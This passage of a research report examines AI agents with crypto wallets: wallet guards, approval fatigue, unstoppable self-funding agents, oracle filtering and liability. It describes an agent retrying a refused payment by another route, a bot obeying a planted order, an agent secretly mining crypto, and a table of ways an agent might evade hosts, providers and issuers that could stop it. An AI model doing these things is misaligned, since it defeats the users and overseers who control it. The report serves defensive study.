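The user has lost $32,000, but none of the loss counts toward the spending cap. The attacker can then buy the 20 ETH from the pool for $16,000, ignoring fees. Every step used a permitted function, and the money from the sale went to the user's own account.

A minimum-output check would cancel this sale. Exchange contracts usually offer one, but whoever builds the transaction chooses the minimum, and a misled agent can set it to zero. The check protects the user only if independent software chooses the number. At an oracle price of $2,400 and a tolerance of 1%, the minimum for 20 ETH is:

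20 × 2,400 × 0.99 = $47,520

Ghosh built a guard that applies this idea to the whole wallet. It simulates a proposed transaction and calculates how every balance would change. It then checks the result against the user's policy for all prices within 0.5% of the oracle's. The guard sends the wallet contract a set of minimum balances along with the transaction, and if any balance ends up below its minimum, the contract undoes the whole transaction.

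The last step matters because the state of the blockchain can change between the check and the transaction. Ghosh tested the guard and two simpler defences on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios, all scripted on a private test chain:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios stopped | Harmless scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and policy check before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% |
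| The same, with limits enforced by the wallet contract | 93.6% | 97.5% |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50, but the full guard kept the attacker from gaining anything in any of them. In one group, a token's owner raised its transfer fee from zero to between 30% and 90% just before a payment. The user's account sent the expected amount, so only a check on the recipient's balance revealed the theft.

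Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard, so the percentages do not predict how often the guard would work in practice. The comparison is still good evidence of what a simulation cannot detect. The guard used a median of 41,100 gas, about twice as much as a plain transfer.

The guard still allows small losses within the tolerance, such as $480 on a $48,000 sale, and only its budget for total losses limits them. In the tests, this budget was $5,000 per session and also counted ordinary fees and the effect of each trade on the price. Over five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, the guard blocked a total of nine transactions in three sessions because of the budget. A budget small enough to make theft unattractive may therefore also stop an honest agent that trades often.

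### Delays, second signatures and pauses

A wallet contract can hold a transaction for a fixed time before running it, so that the owner can cancel it. The delay has to be longer than the time the owner needs to notice a problem. For example, a 24-hour delay won't prevent a theft that the owner takes 36 hours to notice.

Delays suit changes that are rarely urgent, such as adding a recipient, raising the cap or replacing a key. Lowering the cap should take effect at once. Loan repayments should also go through immediately, because the price can reach the liquidation level during a delay. Moonwell's borrowers lost collateral while the correction of a false price went through a vote and a waiting period.

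The wallet can require a second signature, for example from the user's phone, for payments above a certain amount. A compromised agent then cannot make a large payment alone. If a program gives the second signature automatically, it is in effect a policy check on another machine and stops only the payments that its rules reject.

A pause suspends the agent's rights until the owner restores them. This can do harm if ETH falls during the pause, because the agent cannot repay its loan. A better design blocks transfers, trades and new loans but still allows repayments to the lending contract.

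### What a person sees before approving

An approval request can show a transaction's raw data or its effects, but few people can read the 68 bytes of a repayment call. For the loan, a useful request would show that the agent's proposed payment of 20,000 USDC to the lending contract would reduce the debt from $180,000 to $160,000 and the liquidation price from $2,250 to $2,000.

Uninformative requests are a common problem with agents that work on computer files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agent failures and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone ahead on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

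The agent should not write the transaction description that approvers read, since a compromised agent could describe a theft as a repayment. Approvers may rely on misleading screens, as Bybit's employees did, so a separate program has to decode the transaction and show the result on a device the agent does not control.

Even an accurate simulation can mislead a reviewer. Ghosh asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to approve or reject proposed transactions, with and without simulation results. With the results, it rejected all five swaps in a fake pool, compared with one without them. But it also approved all five transactions with a pool whose code the attacker replaced after the check, compared with two without the results. The samples are very small, and Ghosh did not test people, but a reassuring preview could affect them in the same way.

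### Attention and volume

People become less likely to refuse a dangerous request as they review more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands from a coding agent. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

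Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default in its product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no money or work of their own at stake, and people guarding their savings may check more closely. These caveats do less to explain the decline within a session.

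Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. An agent that stops asking after 50 approvals could therefore be wrong to assume that its user trusts it.

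Letting users set rules in advance reduces the number of approval requests, but it may not improve protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background supervising a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a model's review, and others chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

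The participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. But the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than for those who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than for the model's review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The loan agent's rules should therefore forbid outright whatever it never needs to do.

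An agent may keep trying after a user refuses a request. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that after several refusals the agent carried on with a different approach. For example, if a user refuses a payment in USDC, the agent may ask to swap the USDC for ETH and send the ETH to the same address. A wallet rule that restricts recipients applies to both attempts.

### When the agent should ask

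Asking takes time, which can be expensive for a loan close to liquidation. Suppose that a payment of A dollars is fraudulent or mistaken with probability p, in which case the user would lose all of it, and that the user would notice the problem with probability c. Waiting for an answer brings a probability h of a liquidation, which would cost $9,000. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × c × A > 9,000 × h, which means A > 9,000 × h / (p × c)

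With p = 1% and c = 50%, the threshold is $18,000 if the user is asleep and the wait carries a 1% chance of liquidation. If ETH is just above $2,250 and that chance is 30%, the threshold rises to $540,000, which is more than the whole account is worth, so the agent should not wait.

The user's attention matters just as much. If the user notices only 13.6% of bad payments, as in Anthropic's test, the threshold for the overnight wait is about $66,000 instead of $18,000. A very low threshold can defeat its purpose, because the user gives each request less attention when there are more of them.

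The probability of fraud also depends on where the money goes, so a single dollar threshold is too crude. A thief gains little from a payment that reduces the user's own debt, so the agent can make such repayments without asking, up to its cap. The agent should always ask before paying a new address. Such a payment is rarely urgent, so it should lapse if the user does not answer.

### Why the ledger does not contain the reason

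A blockchain permanently records that the account repaid $20,000, when it did so and which key authorised the payment. It does not record the agent's mandate, the ETH price it had read or whether a person approved the payment. It also omits payments that a policy check refused, even though ten refused payments to the same unknown address would be an early sign of an attack.

Algithami's survey, from January 2026, proposes a standard document to fill part of this gap, the Policy Decision Record. For the loan, it would work as follows:

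1. The agent writes down its intent in a standard format, for example to pay exactly 20,000 USDC to the lender before 3 p.m.
2. A policy engine, separate from the agent, tests the intent against the user's rules.
3. The engine signs a record with its own identity, the user's account, the intended signer, the times of issue and expiry, a hash of the intent, and the decision to approve or reject. It can add stricter limits, such as a lower amount.
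4. The agent passes the intent and the record to the signer, a program that controls the key.
5. The signer checks the engine's signature, the expiry time and that the record is meant for it. It also recomputes the hash, applies any stricter limits and only then signs a transaction.

The hash stops a compromised agent from getting approval for a repayment and then presenting a different intent. But it covers only the intent, so the record would still be valid if the transaction were built incorrectly. The proposed fields also omit the version of the rules. If the user changed the cap on Tuesday, an auditor could not tell from the record alone which cap the engine had applied. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends policy hashes among other controls, and adding one to the record would solve this problem.

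The record shows that the engine approved the repayment, but explaining why the agent proposed it requires a fuller log. For each decision, Barton and colleagues kept the user's settings, the complete prompt, the model's answer, the results of the checks and the outcome on the blockchain. With such a log, a reviewer can distinguish a model's mistake from a contradictory instruction, an outdated memory or a trade that the checks rightly rejected. Because the settings were on the blockchain, outsiders could also confirm what a user had asked for.

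An operator could rewrite a private log after a loss. Publishing a hash of each entry on the blockchain when the agent acts would expose later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start. The test with swapped token names showed that the model's explanation is also unreliable evidence of its reasons.

### Losses and the limits that could have stopped them

The table sets the losses described so far against a limit that would probably have prevented or greatly reduced each one:

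| Loss | What went wrong | Limit | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets, 2022, about $110 million | A trader borrowed against a token whose price he had pushed up | A cap on total borrowing against that token | Protocol |
| Bybit, 2025, $1.4 billion | Employees approved a transfer that their screens misdescribed | A separate device that decodes each transaction | Approval step |
| AIXBT, 2025, about $100,000 | An intruder used the agent's dashboard | A second signature from outside the dashboard | Wallet contract |
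| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026, $250,000 to $450,000 on paper | The agent gave away its whole token balance | A cap on each gift | Policy check or wallet contract |
| Moonwell, February 2026, $1.78 million in bad debt | The contract valued cbETH at $1.12 | Rejection of implausible prices | Protocol |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026, $150,000 to $200,000 | Bankr's bot obeyed a planted order | A ban on orders from Grok's replies, or a daily cap | Policy check or wallet contract |
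| Bankr's users, May 2026, $170,000 or more | Unclear | A daily cap, if someone stole the agent's keys and the owners' keys were safe | Wallet contract |
| JaredFromSubway, June 2026, about $15 million | The bot left withdrawal permissions open to fake contracts | Cancellation of unused permissions after each trade | Wallet contract |

A $5,000 daily cap would have reduced the estimated $174,000 loss from Grok's wallet by about 97%, provided that it counted the DRB tokens at their market price. It would also have blocked any large transfer that the owner wanted. The right rule is much easier to identify after a loss than before it. The table probably exaggerates how often a simple limit would be enough, because investigators have explained most of its cases in some detail, and unexplained losses rarely make it into such a table.

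## Stopping an agent and finding who is responsible

Spending caps and approvals protect a user who wants them. A criminal who runs an agent will not set a cap, and a developer could build an agent that nobody can switch off. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that blockchains let agents cause kinds of harm that do not arise with ordinary money. They call these autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

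In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying early investors with later investors' money. A human fraudster could run the same scheme through a bank, so the argument depends on what the blockchain changes.

### Three harms compared with a bank account

If an agent runs a fraudulent scheme through a blockchain contract that has no administrator, it may be impossible to stop the harm. The contract needs nobody to run it, so it would keep accepting deposits even after someone had found the agent and shut it down. If the agent used a bank account instead, the bank could close the account and perhaps return some payments. Banks also fail to stop many frauds in time, but those frauds end when the people behind them stop running them.

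A blockchain account has no name attached, so investigators may be unable to connect a scheme to the agent or its operator. Fraudsters with bank accounts can hide behind shell companies, but the bank still has a named customer, which gives the police a place to start. Blockchain payments are public, however, so investigators can often follow the money to an exchange that knows its customers' identities. Mixers, which pool and redistribute coins, make this harder.

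Marino and Juels add that observers may not be able to tell an agent's transactions from a person's, so nobody can measure how much harm agents cause. Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to confirm that advertised AI funds really used AI to trade.

A smart contract pays automatically as soon as its conditions are met, so an agent can hire people who have no reason to trust it. With ordinary money, an escrow company could hold the payment, but its staff could refuse an illegal job and a court could order them to return the money. A smart contract has no staff who could refuse, and it may pay long after the agent that created it has stopped running. The contract usually needs an oracle to confirm that someone has done the work.

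Marino and Juels argue that agents can work at a much larger scale, make mistakes, and pursue money as a step towards some other goal. This is their reply to the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by software instead of people. They report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

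Scale is the easiest of these differences to quantify. In The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026), the executive Ryan Kirkley says that hacking one person worth $20,000 used to take too much time. If 1% of attempts succeed, each attempt is worth $200 on average, which is less than a week of a person's work would cost but more than enough to cover an agent that costs $5 to run.

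The same calculation applies to theft from bank accounts, so cheaper crime is not specific to blockchains. The claim of a new kind of harm is more convincing for a contract that outlasts everyone involved. Marino and Juels also accept that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and occasional rollbacks weaken the properties their argument relies on.

### What an unstoppable agent would need

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an agent that nobody can shut down. Someone could release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself. Such an agent would need money, computing power, a private key that no person holds, and code that no person can alter. Ari Juels co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, so its agreement with his paper is not independent support.

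Money has to keep coming in. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over a period. The right side is the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting a server, paying blockchain fees and repeating failed work.

The agent also has to buy computing power without proving who it is. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, points out that Venice.ai already sells access to open models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Networks of independently owned machines sell computing power in a similar way.

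*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate the key to their funds inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where even the developer cannot extract it. The developer can also leave out any way to update the agent's code. But whoever owns the machine can unplug it, and then nobody can reach the agent's money unless another TEE has a copy of the key.

An agent could reduce that risk by running copies on several hosts. Qu, Zhao and colleagues reason that the copies survive if new ones appear faster than hosts shut old ones down. Suppose a copy costs $300 to set up and earns a surplus of $10 a day, so it can pay for another every 30 days. If hosts take 60 days on average to remove a copy, each produces two others and their number grows, but if hosts take only 20 days, each produces 0.67 on average and the copies eventually die out.

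This assumes that hosts remove copies one at a time. If all the copies use the same model provider, closing one account could stop them all at once.

Allen and colleagues report that models can already copy themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs but could not complete the whole process on outside infrastructure, particularly where it required proof of identity. Newer models may do better, and services that accept cryptocurrency without an account remove the identity check.

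### A wallet does not make an agent independent

A wallet lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, which an ordinary bank's software can also do. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues object that this confuses two meanings of the word, neither of which applies to an agent just because it has a wallet: an agent is autonomous if it chooses its own actions, and a smart contract is autonomous if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down.

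The loan agent can spend $20,000 without approval, but its operator can switch off the server at any time. An owner can also keep the power to stop an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues describe a design in which all copies of an agent share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the money. They expect such designs to appear before fully independent ones because the developer can profit from them.

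### Attempts at self-funding agents

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced what he called the first AI that earns its own existence. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, his system, Automaton, starts with a crypto wallet, pays its own running costs and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can build websites or sell services and use any profit to fund a copy of itself, though the article doesn't report any earnings.

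Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that putting more distance between people and AI was not good for the world. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* adds that the claim that the system is sovereign conflicts with its dependence on models run by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another project did produce a copy, but the agent's owner supplied the money. Roland Bewick said that his agent had used a Bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy model credits for a second agent, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw*. The second agent now works on marketing for Alby, which makes the wallet, so the story also promotes Alby. If the account is accurate, it shows that an agent can buy what a copy needs, but not that it can earn the money to do so.

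Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, comes closer to the full design. Its agents run in TEEs, hold their own wallets, sell new tokens to raise money and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study of the project that recorded both survival and extinction. Token sales depend on speculators, so the money may stop when they lose interest.

The most detailed accounts come from blogs written in the agents' own names, and nobody has verified them. samiopenlife's *the paper got rejected here is what it cost* reports spending about $2,370 on model access over 75 days and earning $50, with outside funding covering the difference. Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent* describes more than 230 hours on a hosting service, with about $7.61 in credits left.

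Qu, Zhao and colleagues mention an agent that made about $200 in a week, before costs, from more than 2,000 blog posts. They report that one cheap model costs about $1 an hour to run. At that rate, a week would cost $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. They also cite a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Newer models probably complete more, but none of these cases shows an agent that reliably supports itself over a long period.

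### Where people can still intervene

Even an agent with enough money depends on companies that can refuse to serve it:

| Who can intervene | What they can do | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Switch off the server | Run a copy elsewhere |
| Model provider | Close the account or refuse requests | Use an open model on another service |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze tokens at an address | Hold ETH, which has no issuer |
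| Exchange | Identify the customer and refuse to convert the money | Use an exchange with weak checks, or trade directly with others |
| Oracle operator | Refuse to answer a contract | Write the contract to use another oracle |
| Website or shop | Block agents from buying | Buy elsewhere, or pose as a person |

Some of these companies already intervene. Allen and colleagues report that the stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can pay in crypto.

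A failure at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025 showed how much of the industry depends on such companies. It took the exchange Coinbase and the trading platform Robinhood offline within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running (Wu, 2026, *Where AI meets blockchain*). An agent that relied on those services would have stopped, but its published contracts would still have worked.

Each workaround in the table has a drawback. An agent that avoids stablecoins risks losing half the value of its reserve, and one that avoids the large model providers may have to use a weaker model. An agent that earns $10 a day may not be able to afford several workarounds at once, but a criminal group with other income could.

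Marino and Juels call for further controls, such as kill switches for contracts that agents publish, reversible transactions, and proof of human approval for unusual payments. They want to apply these controls only to agents, to win support from other blockchain users. But they also argue that nobody can reliably tell agents from people and, if so, this would be difficult. They propose testing before release whether models can learn to use cryptocurrency without being given the tools. These tests do not require telling agents from people, but they do not constrain anyone who modifies an open model afterwards.

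### Contracts that pay for crimes

An oracle can decide whether a contract pays, so its operator can prevent some crimes. Juels and colleagues warned in 2016 that a contract could offer a reward for a crime. People who offer such rewards normally have to find someone who trusts them to pay, and a contract removes that obstacle by holding the money. However, the contract had no way to confirm from news reports that the crime had happened. Allen and colleagues point out that a language model connected through an oracle could check the news for it. They present this as a future risk and report no real case.

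They propose that oracle operators have their models refuse requests that appear to serve such a contract. A model may not be able to tell a request's purpose from the question alone. "Has someone damaged this monument?" could come from a contract that rewards vandalism or from one that insures the monument, so they suggest also showing the model the contract's code.

A filter would still make mistakes. Suppose an oracle receives a million requests, ten of them from criminal contracts. A filter that catches 90% of the criminal requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the others would block payment for nine crimes and refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests. More than 99% of its refusals would be wrong. People could review the refused requests, but an insured museum might wait longer for its money, and a contract without a fallback could lock the money permanently.

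A rival operator could also offer an oracle that refuses no requests. Allen and colleagues warn that criminals could use such an oracle to avoid the filters if it were trustworthy and resistant to censorship. However, its operator would have to win the trust of people who expect to be cheated, and would be a target for the police. A false news story could also cause the oracle's model to trigger payment for a crime that never happened. Juels is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops the Chainlink network, whose oracles would be among those expected to refuse. His position makes the proposal more relevant in practice, but it also gives him an interest in presenting unfiltered competitors as dangerous.

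### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

If the loan agent sends its $20,000 to a stranger's address by mistake, the stranger may have a legal duty to return it, as with a mistaken bank transfer. But the user first has to find out who the stranger is. If they can't, they bear the loss unless someone else is legally responsible for it.

Trading platforms generally try to rule this out in their terms. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the published terms of five companies that offer AI trading agents to the public and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood, for example, says that customers assume all risk for an agent's trades and that it does not supervise the agents they connect. SIPC, the US scheme that protects brokerage customers, covers up to $500,000 if a broker fails and assets are missing, but it does not cover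 an agent's bad trade at a solvent broker.

**The developer or operator** is the most likely target of a claim. Wu writes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, such as that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss.

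In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for those who provide or deploy AI systems, but it does not say who must compensate a user for a bad trade. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable without fault. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it probably would not cover a bad trade. Whether a stolen token counts as property or data under the directive is untested. National contract and negligence law would still apply.

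**The model provider** is less directly connected to the loss. The user would have to show that the model caused it, rather than the prompt, the data or the software that built the transaction. This can be hard to prove. In the Moonwell case, the public record did not even show whether Claude had written the faulty line.

**The protocol** may have no company behind it. If it does, US courts have been reluctant to hold that company responsible for what other people do with its code. In February 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of securities claims against the developer of Uniswap, brought by people who had bought fraudulent tokens through the exchange, but sent their state-law claims back to the lower court. Three months later, the judge in the Mango Markets case acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, partly because the platform had no terms of service. A protocol's written rules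 may therefore matter when an agent does something that the code allows but the designers did not intend.

None of these decisions involved an AI agent. After the losses described earlier, victims mostly depended on voluntary compensation, which Bankr promised, Moonwell proposed and Polymarket refused.

### When nobody runs the agent

Financial regulation usually applies to whoever operates a service. In 2013 FinCEN, the US agency that enforces rules against money laundering, distinguished users of virtual currency from businesses that exchange or administer it. Only the businesses count as money transmitters, which must register and monitor their customers. By this logic, an agent that spends its owner's money would probably count as a user's tool. An agent that moves other people's money for a fee looks more like a business, but FinCEN wrote the guidance for people and companies.

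Its 2019 guidance extended the category to mixers, and prosecutors later charged Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. A Dutch court had convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024, and he appealed. Allen and colleagues explain that the US argument depends more on maintaining the service than on having written a contract that nobody can change. If an agent maintained the service by itself, a court would first have to decide who the operator was.

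Acting against the contract itself may also fail. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, because something nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. Other courts might disagree, and the ruling does not protect people who use such contracts for crime.

The EU's main crypto regulation, MiCA, leaves a similar gap. It requires crypto companies to get a licence, but its preamble excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. MiCA does not define how decentralised a service has to be. An agent that sells trading services while its developer still collects the profits would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

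Wu considers it unresolved who is responsible when anonymous developers deploy agents on decentralised infrastructure. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* claims that responsibility is spread over model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop the agent. This is overstated, since a computing provider can switch off its own machines. A court could ask whether a provider that knew about the harm should have switched them off, but it is unclear how the court would treat a provider that could not see what its customer was running.

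Some scholars propose giving blockchain systems legal personality, and Allen and colleagues suggest that this might extend to agents. A victim could then sue the agent, but could recover only what it owned, which in Fortune Cat's case was about $7.61. A law could require developers to provide a deposit or insurance before they release such an agent. An anonymous developer could ignore this requirement, so enforcement would again depend on the hosts, exchanges and stablecoin issuers that the agent uses.
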